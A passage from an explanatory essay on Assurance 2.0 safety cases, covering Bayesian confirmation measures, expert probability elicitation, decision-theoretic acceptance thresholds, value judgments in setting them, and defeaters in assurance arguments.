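| Likelihood ratio | 2.98 | 7.46 |
| Good | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | 0.50 | 0.76 |
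| Keynes | 0.0043 | 0.0042 |
| Eells | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |

The prior is slightly higher in the right-hand column because a testable specification is also more likely to be a right one.

When a claim is already probable, evidence divides the remaining doubt by roughly the likelihood ratio. The tests alone reduce the doubt to about a third of its previous value, from 1.49% to 0.51%. After the testability check, they reduce it to about a seventh, from 1.10% to 0.15%.

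The reported probabilities are consistent with each other but, as in the earlier version of the model, they do not follow from the printed inputs. With those inputs, incorrect software passes about 14% of the time without the testability check and 8% with it, so the likelihood ratios are about 7 and 13 instead of the reported 3 and 7.5. The check still helps, but the tests look about twice as good. The reported figures would require incorrect software to pass about 86% of the time when the oracle is bad, whereas the printed table has 30%. Changing that one entry affects the likelihood ratio almost as much as adding the testability check does, which shows how sensitive these scores can be. No real system depends on the mistake, since all the inputs are invented.

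### When the measures disagree

In the table, the testability check makes the tests much better at distinguishing correct software from incorrect software, so they score higher on Good's measure and on Kemeny and Oppenheim's. They score slightly lower on Keynes's and Eells's measures, because the check has already raised the prior and left the tests less room to raise the probability further. An assessor who relied on either of these two measures would conclude that improving the tests had made them slightly less valuable.

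In a starker hypothetical case, evidence raises the probability of a claim from 99% to 99.99%, with a likelihood ratio of about 100. This evidence scores 0.0043 on Keynes's measure and 0.0099 on Eells's, practically the same as the tests alone, although their likelihood ratio is 3.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that different measures can rank evidence differently. This doesn't worry them much, because assurance requires strong confirmation and they expect all the measures to agree when confirmation is strong. The example above challenges that expectation, because evidence that cuts the doubt to a hundredth is strong by any ordinary standard, yet Keynes's and Eells's measures score it only slightly higher than evidence that cuts the doubt to a third. Claims in assurance cases often start out probable, because competent engineers have been trying to make them true, so this problem will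 not be rare.

Crupi and colleagues collected eight measures from the literature and found four imaginary pieces of evidence that the measures rank in eight different ways. Here are the scores on the four measures above. (Good's was not among the eight, since it ranks evidence in the same order as Kemeny and Oppenheim's.)

| Prior and posterior | Keynes | Eells | Good | Kemeny and Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
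| 2% to 32% | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| 15% to 48% | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 50% to 75% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 70% to 98% | 0.15 | 0.28 | 1.32 | 0.91 |

Only the evidence in the bottom row makes its claim nearly certain. It ranks last on Keynes's measure, third on Eells's and a close second on the other two.

Philosophers have long known about such disagreements. *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation* (Fitelson, 1999) showed that many arguments about confirmation tacitly depend on which measure one chooses. *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* (Brössel, 2013) examined four prominent arguments and found that no measure makes all of them valid.

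One of these arguments concerns irrelevant additions to a claim, which could easily occur in an assurance case. Suppose that trials of a hospital pump support the claim that its alarm sounds whenever the tube is blocked. The makers then expand the claim to include that the battery lasts eight hours. The trials had nothing to do with the battery, so their results are just as probable under the expanded claim as under the original one. Keynes's measure, in the form log [ P(E | C) / P(E) ], therefore gives both claims the same score. The other three measures correctly give the expanded claim a lower score.

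Crupi and colleagues propose another test. Evidence that proves a claim should always score higher than evidence that does not. Eells's measure fails, because a proof of a claim that started at 99% scores 0.01, while evidence that takes another claim from 10% to 50% scores 0.40. Kemeny and Oppenheim's was the only one of the eight measures to pass. Crupi and colleagues also offer a new measure that passes, which for supporting evidence is

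[ P(C | E) − P(C) ] / [ 1 − P(C) ]

This is the share of the doubt that the evidence has removed. In the testing example, the tests alone remove 66% of the doubt, and after the testability check they remove 86%. A manager who has never heard of likelihood ratios could probably understand those figures.

A mathematical argument also favors the likelihood ratio. Suppose two pieces of evidence are independent, both when the claim is true and when it is false. One might want each piece to get the same score whether or not the other is already known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, given some basic assumptions, only the likelihood ratio and measures that rank evidence in the same order have this property. The encyclopedia also reports some consensus that Keynes's ratio faces compelling objections as a measure of confirmation. Beyond that, some philosophers defend a single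 measure, while others think different measures capture complementary kinds of support.

For assurance cases, the likelihood ratio or the share of doubt removed seems a much better guide to how strongly evidence supports a claim than the measures of Keynes and Eells, because so many claims start out probable.

### Is it enough to know the prior and the posterior?

Bloomfield and Rushby write that confirmation measures can generally be expressed using only the prior and the posterior, and that they increase with the posterior and decrease with the prior. For the measures of Keynes and Eells, this is obvious from the formulas. Good's measure is the logarithm of the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, so it qualifies as well. With *p* for the prior and *q* for the posterior, Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure becomes

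(*q* − *p*) / (*q* + *p* − 2*pq*)

The word "generally" is important, though, since several well-known measures also depend on P(E), the probability of seeing the evidence in the first place. One of them, due to Carnap, is

P(C and E) − P(C) × P(E)

which equals P(E) × (*q* − *p*). Suppose that a test result with a probability of 50% raises a claim from 50% to 90%. Its score is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20. An engineer then tosses a coin, gets heads and adds this to the test report. The coin has no bearing on the claim, so the posterior is still 90%, but the combined evidence is only half as probable as the test result was. The score falls to 0.10. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer measures that avoid P(E) because irrelevant evidence can manipulate the others in this way.

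Brössel's list includes three more measures that depend on P(E). Mortimer's is P(E | C) − P(E), and Nozick's is P(E | C) − P(E | not C). Christensen and Joyce's is P(C | E) − P(C | not E), the difference between the assessor's confidence in C after a favorable result and after an unfavorable one.

The last of these measures is useful when developers are deciding whether to run tests. In the testing example it comes to 99.49% − 59.21%, or about 40 percentage points, compared with a rise of only one point on Eells's measure. Before anyone ran them, the tests had a 97.6% chance of passing in the model, so a pass changed very little, while a failure would have been very surprising. The 40 points indicate how much the tests could have revealed. Once the results are in, assessors should be more interested in how much the actual result changed confidence in the claim.

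### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities usually come from experts. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking experts how probable the evidence is given the claim, rather than how probable the claim is given the evidence. People often find it easier to predict a concrete observation than to judge a statement about the world. The recommended question also fits how people reason from cause to effect, since a good oracle produces good trial results.

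P(E | not C) is harder to estimate than P(E | C), because "the software is incorrect" covers every possible way for the software to be wrong, and tests may catch some kinds of fault much more often than others. In the testing model, with the inputs as printed, incorrect software passes its tests 6% of the time if its specification was right. If the specification was wrong, the figure is 30%, because the oracle is then probably wrong too. About two-thirds of the possible incorrect systems have a right specification and one-third have a wrong one, so the weighted average is 14%. An expert who thought only of coding mistakes would answer 6%, which would make the likelihood ratio more than twice its proper value.

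Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an oracle that developers validated against the previous version of a system. Because the requirements have since changed "a little", they score the old validation at zero on Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure and conclude that it has no value. This seems too harsh. The validation is useless for the requirements that changed, but it might well have exposed an oracle that was wrong about the others. If half of the ways for the oracle to be wrong concern unchanged requirements, and the validation would have caught all of those, then P(E | not C) is 0.5. Assuming that a sound oracle would certainly have passed, the score is 0.33, which is weak support. The score would be zero for the narrower claim that the oracle is sound *on the changed requirements*.

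Experts may not want to give exact numbers, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a verbal scale with a representative probability for each grade:

- certain: 1.0
- very confident: 0.99
- confident: 0.9
- neutral: 0.5
- surprised: 0.1
- very surprised: 0.01

In the paper's example, an expert who was neutral about a claim becomes confident after seeing the evidence. The evidence scores 0.26 on Keynes's measure, which the paper calls "rather lukewarm", and it suggests asking further questions to find out how well the evidence discriminates. But the highest possible score for a claim that starts at neutral is 0.30, so 0.26 is close to the maximum. The evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9 and seems lukewarm only because its score on Keynes's measure is a small number.

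The scale is also too coarse for claims that are already probable. In the testing example, the prior of 98.51% and the posterior of 99.49% are both closest to "very confident", so an expert who used these words would report no change, and every measure would be zero. Asking about the likelihoods instead avoids this, but the result then depends on which word the expert picks. The 33% chance that incorrect software passes its tests lies between "surprised", which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10, and "neutral", which gives about 2.

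Bloomfield and Rushby offer no data on how far experts disagree when they use this scale, but there are reasons to expect a lot of disagreement. As the previous section mentioned, reviewers of the same industrial safety cases found quite different flaws. People also understand the same words differently. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the statistician David Spiegelhalter on the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, before which decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, with serious consequences. Numbers would have helped there, but they did harm in Bloomfield and Rushby's contrasting example, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Managers trusted numerical estimates of risk, while engineers' serious concerns about seals in cold weather were not expressed in numbers.

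Asking experts for both forms of Keynes's measure is a partial safeguard. The two forms must give the same result, so software can warn experts whose answers conflict. Suppose the evidence raises an expert's confidence in a claim from 0.5 to 0.9, but the expert also thinks the evidence had a 90% chance of appearing overall and the same chance if the claim is true. The first pair of answers implies that the evidence nearly doubled the probability of the claim, and the second implies that it made no difference, so the expert should reconsider the answers. This check cannot detect answers that are consistent but wrong.

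Psychologists have long doubted that people are good at such estimates. In one experiment, subjects read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most of them thought it more probable that she was a bank teller *and* an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby favor a more recent interpretation, in which the subjects were judging how well the description *supports* each statement. The description does support the claim that Linda is a feminist, so on this view the subjects weighed the evidence sensibly, even though their answers about probability were wrong.

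If this is right, confirmation measures correspond to something people do naturally, which counts in their favor. But it also makes elicitation harder, because all of these measures take probabilities as inputs, and an expert who reports support when asked for a probability will supply the wrong inputs. It may be safer to ask experts directly how strongly the evidence favors the claim over its denial, and to work out the posterior separately.

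### Using the measures without numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby think that informal judgments such as "low", "medium" and "high" bring most of the benefit of confirmation measures. In most cases, they do not want assessors to calculate the measures.

Assessors can use the measures without the arithmetic, as prompts for questions. They can ask how confident they were in the claim before they saw the evidence, how likely they would be to see that evidence if the claim were false, and what else might explain it. Different measures are useful because they prompt different questions, and it matters less that their scores disagree. To apply Good's measure, for instance, people who hope a claim is true must imagine in some detail that it is false, which is a reasonable defense against confirmation bias.

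The testing example supports this use of the measures. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the relationships in the model matter more than the values. Their main finding, that the unassessed oracle undermines the tests, holds whether incorrect software passes 33% or 14% of the time. Assessors could have reached this finding by asking how faulty software might pass the tests and noticing that a bad specification can lead to a bad oracle.

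It is less clear how assessors can use informal judgments to decide that evidence is weighty enough to pass a threshold. If incorrect software has a "medium" chance of passing its tests, assessors can see without a calculation that the tests are weak. But if the chance is "low", one assessor may mean 10% and another 0.1%. When correct software almost always passes, those figures give likelihood ratios of about 10 and 1,000. The two assessors would agree that the evidence is strong, even though one thinks it leaves a hundred times as much doubt as the other does.

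## Accepting a claim as a premise, and where to set the threshold

Accepting a claim changes how assessors use it but does not make them more certain of it. The assessor who was 96.7% confident in the test oracle still has 3.3% doubt after she accepts that it is right. Clarissa, the prototype software for Assurance 2.0, lets users record the change by marking an evidential step as "accepted".

Accepting one claim also affects how assessors judge the others. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that all the claims in a sound case must be true, so people who weigh the evidence for one claim implicitly assume the rest. For example, an engineer who estimates how strongly passed tests support a claim about the software will usually assume that the test oracle is correct, and the estimate is wrong if the oracle is wrong.

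### Acceptance and belief

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished acceptance from belief in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. He asked whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors believe or what they accept. A juror may feel sure that a defendant is guilty because of a newspaper story that the judge told the jury to ignore, and still vote to acquit because the evidence in court was too weak.

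People cannot simply decide to believe something, but they can decide to accept it, and they can accept it in one context and not in another. Dellsén, in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, gives the example of a defense lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent while working on the case, but did not accept this when deciding whether to take the case. Acceptance also does not require much confidence. Dellsén mentions a philosophy paper whose two authors noted that they had listed their names in order of how strongly they believed its main thesis.

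Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context that one would not accept in another. An engineer choosing the cable for an elevator might accept that every passenger weighs 100 kilograms, though she knows that most weigh less. She would not accept this when estimating the elevator's electricity bill. It would be a mistake for her to believe it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that truth is the standard of correctness only for belief, not for acceptance. Her premise is a good one for choosing the cable because it errs on the safe side.

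Bratman insists that acceptance is more than supposition or pretence. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, objects that acceptance is a combination of simpler elements, so the term is useful only as shorthand. That may be right, but assurance needs an agreed rule for when people may use a claim as a premise, not a new mental state.

Under Cohen's definition, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without any evidence, but Assurance 2.0 is stricter and lets assessors accept a claim only if the evidence for it is strong. This makes acceptance look rather like belief again, at least on one popular account of belief, which the philosopher Richard Foley named the "Lockean thesis". It holds that a person is justified in believing a claim exactly when it is rational for them to have confidence in it above some threshold.

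A problem with this account is that someone may believe several claims but not what follows from them. Dellsén supposes a threshold of 90% and two independent claims, each with a confidence of 94%. Someone may believe each claim, but they should be only about 88% confident that both are true, so they may not believe the two together. The lottery and preface paradoxes extend the problem to long lists of claims. Yet people who put forward an argument seem committed to what follows from it. Dellsén imagines a scholar who shows an author that the claims in her book entail a controversial conclusion. The author could hardly reply that she stands by every claim but feels no commitment to the conclusion.

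Dellsén's solution is that people must be consistent and follow deductions through in what they accept when they try to explain something, not in what they believe. Assurance arguments seem to fit this well. Developers who accept every premise of a valid argument have to accept its conclusion, or the argument would be pointless. But saying "accept" instead of "believe" doesn't change the probabilities. If the two claims at 94% are independent, there is still about a 12% chance that at least one is false.

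### A threshold from the costs of error

How confident should assessors be before they accept a claim? Decision theory has a simple answer, which Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrates with someone who wants to skate on Lake Carnegie. The skater thinks it four times as likely as not that the ice will hold, which is a confidence of 80%. An afternoon's skating is worth 1 to him, a soaking is worth −1, and staying on the shore is worth 0. The expected value of skating is therefore

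0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

and he should try the ice. If falling in were nine times as bad, the expected value would be 0.8 − 1.8, or −1, and he should stay on the shore with exactly the same confidence in the ice.

The same reasoning gives a general threshold. Let *p* be the posterior probability of a claim, *a* the cost of wrongly accepting it and *r* the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting the claim is a mistake if the claim is false, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − *p*) × *a*. Rejecting it is a mistake if the claim is true, so the expected cost of rejecting is *p* × *r*. Accepting is the cheaper option when

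(1 − *p*) × *a* < *p* × *r*

which rearranges to

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *r*)

For the skater, the threshold is 50% when a soaking is as bad as a missed afternoon, and 90% when the soaking is nine times as bad. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *a* to *r*. If *a* is 1,000 times *r*, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

Suppose the makers of a hospital pump would lose $50 million in compensation and recalls if they wrongly accepted that its alarm works, and would spend $50,000 on another month of trials if they wrongly rejected the claim. The ratio of the first loss to the second is 1,000. If they couldn't run more trials and had to scrap the pump, at a cost of $5 million, the ratio would be 10 and the threshold only 91%. People can usually look for better evidence when they reject a premise in an assurance case, so the loss from wrongly rejecting it is often relatively small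 and the threshold correspondingly high.

The consequences of wrongly accepting a claim also matter, because a false claim does not always lead to disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a claim that a system has no faults that could cause a critical failure. The probability of such a failure is the doubt about this claim multiplied by the probability that a faulty system fails. Aviation regulations seem to be based on the assumption that a faulty system will fail, in which case a failure rate of one in a billion would require 99.9999999% confidence that there are no such faults, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "completely implausible". Early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed instead that every system is faulty, so they required enough testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If they had been 90% confident that the system had no faults, they could have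 reached the same figure by testing for one failure in 100 demands, because 10% doubt multiplied by 1/100 is 1/1,000.

A threshold also determines roughly how many mistakes to expect. If authorities certify ten types of airplane and are exactly 90% confident that each type has no critical faults, they should expect one of the ten to have such faults.

A very high threshold makes the formula hard to apply precisely. On the verbal scale that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for experts, "very confident" means 99% and the next grade is "certain", so an expert using the scale cannot express 99.9% confidence. "Very confident" is enough only if wrongly accepting the claim is less than 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it.

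When rejecting a claim is the worse mistake, the formula gives very low thresholds. Jeffrey takes an example from Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates defends inquiry although he is not sure it can succeed. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, inquiry is rational even with a success rate of one in 1,000. That does not justify using "inquiry will succeed" as a premise. Similarly, a hospital that has run out of ventilators might be right to use an untested one, though the claim that it is safe is probably false. In its assurance case, the hospital should claim that patients are better off with the ventilator than without it, which might well be probable enough to accept.

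### Testing the weight as well as the posterior

The threshold *a*/(*a* + *r*) applies to the posterior probability, so a claim can pass it on weak evidence if its prior probability is high enough. In the same way, the claim that a patient was healthy could pass a threshold of 90% despite a positive test. If an assessor is 99.95% confident in an oracle before she looks at any evidence, the claim already passes a threshold of 99.9%.

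How strong the evidence must be depends on the assessor's prior probability for the claim. To reach a posterior of 99.9%, an assessor who starts at 50% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. The required ratio falls to about 110 for a prior of 90% and about 10 for a prior of 99%.

Strict decision theory supports this. If the posterior takes account of everything the assessor knows, she needs nothing else to minimize the expected loss from a mistake. But the weight of the evidence is worth testing too, because other people have to rely on her decision and cannot examine a prior as they would a test report. If she had no good reasons for her 99.95%, the claim has passed because of her opinion. If she did have good reasons, such as years of experience with similar oracles, the developers can include them in the case as evidence for reviewers to weigh.

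Weighty evidence is not enough by itself either, because even a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises a claim's probability from 1% to only 91%.

### Value judgments in the threshold

Assessors cannot find out by experiment how bad it would be to approve a faulty pump. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists face the same problem whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Rudner wants more evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wonders what probability the Manhattan Project scientists required for the hypothesis that the first atomic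 explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever put the question in that form.

Statisticians conventionally use levels such as 5% and 1% for these decisions, but Rudner quotes a textbook that says that there is "nothing sacred" about these levels and that they have no rigid theoretical justification.

If Rudner is right, it matters who makes the value judgment. A launch date is no evidence that a pump's alarm works, but because a delay is expensive, developers can use the date to argue for a larger *r* and hence a lower threshold. The developers would bear most of the cost of a delay, while patients would suffer most of the harm from a faulty alarm. This is a good reason to have a regulator set the threshold.

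Jeffrey rejects Rudner's premise that scientists accept hypotheses. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis does not specify the vaccine's use. A physician may want to give it to children and a veterinarian to pet monkeys, and the evidence may be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. In that case, neither accepting nor rejecting the hypothesis would suit both users. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for every less critical use. Jeffrey concludes that scientists should report the probability of the hypothesis and let each user decide.

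Rudner had already considered this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which still requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. His reply works for a probability that only expresses someone's degree of belief, since people can be 80% confident of something without accepting anything about their confidence. But many numbers in assurance cases come from calculations. In the earlier testing example, somebody had to decide that the model behind the 99.49% posterior was good enough to use and accept that the test records were genuine.

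Jeffrey acknowledged that his own view requires a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports hypotheses, and that even with such a theory it would be difficult to put into practice. He also acknowledged that it is unlike science as we know it, since textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations without adding how well confirmed they are. He thought these difficulties might be fatal to his view but would not rescue Rudner's.

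Even with a reported probability, someone still has to decide whether to deploy the system. Jeffrey is willing to let scientists decide whether a hypothesis is acceptable, as long as they decide separately for each use. An assurance case is about a particular system in a particular setting, so its evaluators know what depends on their decision. His objection therefore has little force against accepting the top claim.

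This objection is stronger against accepting the premises. A regulator could follow Jeffrey by keeping the probabilities all the way up the argument and applying a single threshold at the top, to the claim that the system is safe. Setting separate thresholds for the premises discards information but lets reviewers check the reasoning by logic. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well people can calculate with probabilities throughout a large argument.

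The problem of the child and the monkey also arises when developers reuse an accepted claim. Bloomfield and Rushby expect widely used theories, such as a theory of testing, to become "pre-certified", so that developers can cite them without re-arguing them. Suppose assessors accept such a theory for an airliner's entertainment system, and other developers later cite it for the flight controls. Assurance 2.0 requires these developers to show that the theory suits its new context. They should also find out how much evidence the original assessors demanded, because it may have been enough only for a system that can fail without hurting anyone.

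### Graded levels

Safety standards sort systems into levels according to the stakes. DO-178C has five levels for aircraft software, from A for the most critical down to E. IEC 61508, the general standard for programmable electronics, has Safety Integrity Levels from 4 down to 1, and ISO 26262, the standard for cars, has a similar scale from D down to A.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, DO-178C and the regulations around it treat Level A as suitable for a failure probability of one in a billion and Level D for one in a thousand. At Levels A to C, developers must write both high-level and low-level requirements, so they can argue from the code to the low-level requirements and from there to the high-level ones. At Level D, they may argue directly from the code to the high-level requirements. Intuitively, one long step deserves less confidence than two short ones, but it is cheaper and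 may be good enough for less critical software.

These levels apply Rudner's argument by demanding more evidence where a mistake would do more harm. However, they specify the work developers must do, not how confident anyone should be at the end. A developer who has met Level A can cite the standard to support a failure probability of one in a billion. Bloomfield and Rushby call this an "indirect" assessment because the number comes from the standard rather than from an analysis of the particular software. As Barrett and colleagues point out, frontier AI has no such standard, so its developers have to work out for themselves how much assurance is enough.

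In Assurance 2.0, even the arguments for less critical items must be sound, but assessors may lower some of the thresholds for evidence and rigor to save money. Bloomfield and Rushby think numerical estimates of confidence are useful here, because they show how much each saving reduces confidence.

They do not give a number for how much weight of evidence is sufficient. They suggest that assessors find suitable thresholds by experimenting with numbers, and they advise against making the score on any particular measure a rigid criterion. The statistical method they use to predict long-term safety does need a prior confidence of more than 90% that the system has no critical faults, but this is a requirement on the probability of the top claim, not on the weight of any piece of evidence. They expect people to decide whether a case is good enough by considering many factors together.

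This caution is understandable, given how rough the underlying probabilities are. But two assessors who never state their thresholds may be using very different ones without realizing it, and outsiders can't object to either. Rudner warned against making value decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", and wanted scientists to make them precisely. Evaluators could be precise about their value decisions without claiming much precision about probabilities. They could write in their sentencing statement that they regarded wrongly accepting a claim as, say, 1,000 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, and patients or passengers could then argue for a higher ratio.

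*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) replaces the numerical threshold with a checklist. Assessors may treat a claim as true only if they have strong knowledge of it. Otherwise, they normally have to mark it "uncertain". Knowledge counts as strong only if the evidence consistently supports one conclusion and people have looked for contrary evidence. The evidence must also have an uncontroversial interpretation, a trustworthy source, and methods that are recognized or independently reviewed. Assessors with weaker knowledge may still assume the claim if someone can enforce it or will notice when it stops being true.

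In the paper's example, a program that looks for cracks in photographs performs about as well as experts who look at the same photographs. But the experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person, so it remains uncertain whether the program is as good as a physical inspection. The checklist is good at exposing such gaps, although Hafver and colleagues have not yet tried it on real cases. Assessors still have to set a threshold by deciding when there is "enough" evidence. The checklist also leaves out the consequences of a mistake, so it would not distinguish between the vaccine for children and the vaccine for monkeys.

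### Putting the probability inside the claim

Assessors who cannot accept that a reactor's shutdown system will always work may still accept that its failure probability is below one in a thousand. This second claim contains a probability, but it is either true or false, so it can serve as a premise. Hafver and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer stating the probability in the claim to calculating confidence from outside the argument, and that they use probabilistic analysis as evidence for the claim.

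As with the weather forecast, the assessor's confidence is separate from the probability in the claim. Suppose that testers try the shutdown system on 3,000 randomly chosen demands and it works every time. Someone who initially considered every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely would now be about 95% confident that it is below one in a thousand. To be 99.9% confident of the same claim, they would need about 6,900 demands without a failure. The assessors must still decide how confident they need to be to accept it.

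Claims of this kind also work well in deductive arguments. If a pump's sensor misses fewer than one blockage in 10,000, and the alarm fails to sound for fewer than one in 10,000 of the blockages that the sensor detects, then it follows by arithmetic that the alarm stays silent for fewer than two blockages in 10,000. The conclusion includes the possibility of failure, which a premise such as "the sensor detects every blockage" would have hidden.

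Barrett and colleagues describe a choice between two kinds of claim. Developers can make a strong claim, such as that an AI system poses no cyber risk, and probably have less confidence in it. Or they can make a weaker claim, that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a certain amount of harm is no higher than some stated percentage, and have more confidence in it. The weaker claim shows the people who decide on deployment how much risk they are being asked to tolerate. But they need to consider both the failure probability and the assessors' confidence in it. A very low failure probability provides little assurance if the assessors are only 60% confident in it, and developers can make a claim easier to accept by allowing more failures.

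The method suits events that happen with some frequency, such as sensor failures, but is much less suitable for a claim like "the specification is right". A specification is either right or wrong, and testers cannot run it 3,000 times to see how often it is right. An assessor who is 99% confident in it is describing the limits of her knowledge, and to use the claim as a premise she has to accept it despite her remaining doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a case could combine the two approaches, with chance events inside the claims and doubts like hers in a separate assessment of confidence.

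## Defeaters, residual doubts and indefeasible justification

*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) borrows an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Clocks are usually right, so she had a decent reason for her belief and might have been 99% confident in it, which is enough to pass many thresholds. But a threshold is little help against a possibility that nobody considered, such as the clock having stopped. If she had looked an hour later, the same reason would have given her a false belief.

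### Knowledge and luck

Philosophers traditionally analyzed knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples with the same pattern as the stopped clock. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith then gets the job himself, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His conclusion was true and he had good reasons for his premises, but hardly anyone would say that he knew it.

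Smith reasoned much as assessors do in Assurance 2.0. He accepted a well-supported premise and made a valid deduction from it, but he could not have learned from the deduction that the premise was false. Developers might similarly start from a false claim about a hospital pump's alarm, deduce that the pump will harm nobody, and be right only because the tube never gets blocked.

Many philosophers concluded that "justified" had to mean something stronger. In 1969 Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson defined knowledge as *undefeated* justified true belief, and in 1971 Peter Klein proposed a similar condition. Roughly, a defeater is a truth that would destroy a person's justification if they learned it, and a justification is indefeasible if it has no defeaters. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater for Alice's belief, so she does not know the time.

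Lehrer and Paxson saw that this simple version is too strict. Suppose we see Tom Grabit steal a book from the library. Unknown to us, his mother has said that he is away on a trip and that his identical twin is in the library. If we learned only that she had said this, we could no longer justifiably blame Tom. But his mother has dementia, there is no twin, and Tom did steal the book. It seems wrong that a confused remark we never heard should deprive us of knowledge. Lehrer and Paxson therefore counted a truth as a defeater only if the person was justified in believing it to be false. The stopped clock still counts, because Alice was justified in believing that it had not stopped, but the mother's remark does not, because we had no view about what she had said. Another fix is to ignore any defeater that is itself defeated, but Rushby notes that this seems to invite an infinite regress.

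He leaves the debate here, because only someone omniscient could check a condition that covers every truth. His condition for assurance is instead that we cannot imagine new information that would make us retract our belief in the case. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby require that "no credible new information would change the assessment", and elsewhere they refer instead to the decision to deploy.

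This condition is weaker in two ways. First, facts that nobody has any reason to suspect do not count against a case, so a case can satisfy the condition and still have a false conclusion. Second, new information matters only if it would change the decision. Alice fails even this condition, since anyone can imagine a stopped clock, and she could have ruled that out by watching the second hand or checking her phone.

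### Three kinds of defeater

Rushby compares defeaters to hazards: a defeater threatens an argument as a hazard threatens a system. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones, and according to Bloomfield and Rushby, Charles Weinstock and colleagues later added undermining defeaters when they adapted the idea to assurance. All three can arise in the testing example, in which developers argue from passed tests to correct software:

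- A *rebutting* defeater contradicts a claim. For example, an operator saw the software produce a wrong result last night, so it is not correct.
- An *undercutting* defeater challenges the step from the premises to the claim. For example, every test lasted less than an hour, so the software could pass them all and still fail after running for a week.
- An *undermining* defeater challenges the evidence. For example, the engineers may have tested last month's version of the software.

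Knowing which kind of defeater they face helps developers respond. If they tested the wrong version, they can rerun the tests on the right one. If the tests were too short, repeating them won't help. The developers need longer tests or a narrower claim, such as that the software works correctly when operators restart it every hour. If the operator's report is accurate, they have to fix the software.

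### From a doubt to a decision

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, a reviewer who has a vague doubt, such as "I think there is something wrong here", attaches it to a particular part of the argument. Someone then investigates the doubt and either dismisses it or refines it into a specific defeater, such as "the engineers tested last month's version". The defeater is itself a claim, so it can have its own argument and evidence. Until someone resolves the defeater, the claim that the software passed its tests counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, however good the other evidence is.

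If the build records show that the engineers tested the right version, the developers have refuted the defeater and the original argument stands. A reviewer can still challenge the build records with a second defeater aimed at the refutation. Refuting a defeater is sometimes easy. In one of Rushby's examples, a reviewer disputes that all men are mortal by citing a CD called "The Immortal James Brown", and the reply is that James Brown is dead.

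If the records show instead that the engineers tested the wrong version, the defeater is true. The claim that the software is correct remains unsupported, but it isn't necessarily false, since the current version might be fine. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that concluding the claim is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, because false premises do not refute a conclusion that true ones would have established. The developers have to repair the argument, and perhaps the system too. They can then mark the defeater as "addressed" and keep it as a comment for later readers.

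The remaining option is to accept a defeater as a residual doubt, if the risk is small enough. Barrett and colleagues treat a case as incomplete until its developers have dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

Good records of defeaters matter because later reviewers will often have the same doubts. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 papers and concluded that documentation of defeaters is inconsistent and often poor. They propose a standard card that records, among other things, who raised a defeater, why it was dismissed and what risk remains. They have applied the card to two example systems but have not yet studied how well it works for other users.

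### Residual doubts

Engineers may design a system to withstand two faults because experience suggests that no mission will involve more, though a third is still possible. They could add the assumption that there will be at most two faults, but Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to attach an unresolved defeater, which makes the concern more visible.

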